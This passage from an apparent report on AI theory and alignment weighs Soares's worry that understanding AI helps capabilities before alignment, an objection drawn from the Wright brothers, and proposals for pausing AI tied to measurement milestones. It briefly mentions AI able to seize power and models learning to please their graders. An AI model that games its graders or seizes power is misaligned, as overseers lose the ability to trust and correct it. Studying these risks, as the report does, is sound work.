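Nate Soares, who named the "sharp left turn", thinks that progress in understanding AI could itself be dangerous. In his 2023 post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that if we could see how language models calculate their outputs, we would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Researchers would have to untangle the mess to point such a system at a goal, and in doing so they would see what was making it inefficient. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. Someone would use the capability gains, and alignment would always be catching up. He also says AI will be useful for capabilities research long before it is useful for alignment research.

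The mathematical theory in this report has so far helped more with training models than with aligning them. muP made large models cheaper to tune, and Simon and colleagues list better optimisers among the theory's successes, but nobody has yet used learning mechanics to guarantee anything about a model's goals. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI will produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He calls pretraining a "less interpretable" process than ordinary software design, and he made no comparable forecast for understanding what it produces.

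Interpretability fits Soares's argument less well. Sparse transformers are easier to interpret than ordinary ones but need far more computing power to reach the same capability. Researchers have used attribution graphs and audits mainly to learn about models' behaviour. More importantly, developers have improved AI very quickly by trial and error, with little help from theory. If that continues, a better theory might add only slightly to capabilities that would have arrived anyway, yet could still be the only way to get certain guarantees. Soares may therefore be right about the order in which the benefits arrive, but the order may not matter very much. It would matter more if theory began to contribute a large share of the capability gains, as AI-generated theory might.

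A commenter on Soares's post raised a different objection, citing the Wright brothers. According to the commenter, the brothers built better and better gliders, collected their own data when they found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, and solved the control problem quickly once their gliders flew well enough. People sometimes say instead that they solved steering before they added an engine. On the commenter's view, alignment researchers need capable systems to learn from, and a theory developed without them would probably be wrong.

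The history of deep learning theory supports the commenter, since theorists learned about scaling laws and the limits of classical bounds from networks that already worked. But the Wrights could learn from a glider crash because the damage was tolerable. Soares argues that no laboratory test can reproduce the situation of an AI able to seize power, so the theory has to be right the first time it matters. He compares such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which passed thousands of tests and is good enough for launching a satellite, but would fail for a spacecraft near the speed of light. Theories that AI agents had fitted to a million small training runs could fail in the same way.

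Soares would like AI to become a science again, but only if something prevents others from using that science to build dangerous systems first. Otherwise he would rather stop altogether. He also doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from fake ones while the field has no mature theory. Machine-checked proofs would make this easier, but only for people who already agreed on the definitions.

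### What buying time would change

Kosoy responds to proposals for delaying dangerous AI by asking, "buying us time for what?" Her answer is foundational theory. She says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has supported her work, concluded from shorter timelines that there was no time left to develop the theory, so it moved from theory to public outreach and policy.

Pachocki's proposal would tie any delay to progress in understanding AI. According to Kaplan's summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.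 He also argues that the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

This last effect would be especially unfortunate for theorists, because a limit on pretraining loss would slow the part of training they understand best and encourage the part in which models may be learning to please their graders. The milestones would also need to be chosen carefully, since researchers could meet one for predicting a model's loss and still be unable to say anything about its goals.

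Christiano expects that even successful efforts at delay would gain months or years rather than decades. He thinks a four-year delay would be very challenging and less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. (Political support for a longer one may be growing. Levine reports that by September 2026 a member of the British House of Commons had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and another bill was planned in the US Congress.) Four years is less than half the time Simon and colleagues expect to need at the current pace. If AI made theorists two to four times as productive, they could do eight to sixteen years of work in that time. That could be enough for their ten problems, though not for a full theory of language models.

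A pause would do little to help AI prove theorems, which already takes only days or weeks. It would give people more time for the slower work of testing definitions on large networks and understanding the results before relying on them. If it covered every stage of training, it would also keep the systems from changing while researchers studied them.

Christiano doubts that people would use the time well if they started from nothing. He imagines a chaotic period with most attention on immediate threats, and he doesn't expect people to learn from the failures of existing methods what should replace them. He thinks AI would be least useful for ambitious projects that nobody had yet organised into well-defined pieces. So the more work people do beforehand on finding the right definitions, the more a few extra years would help.
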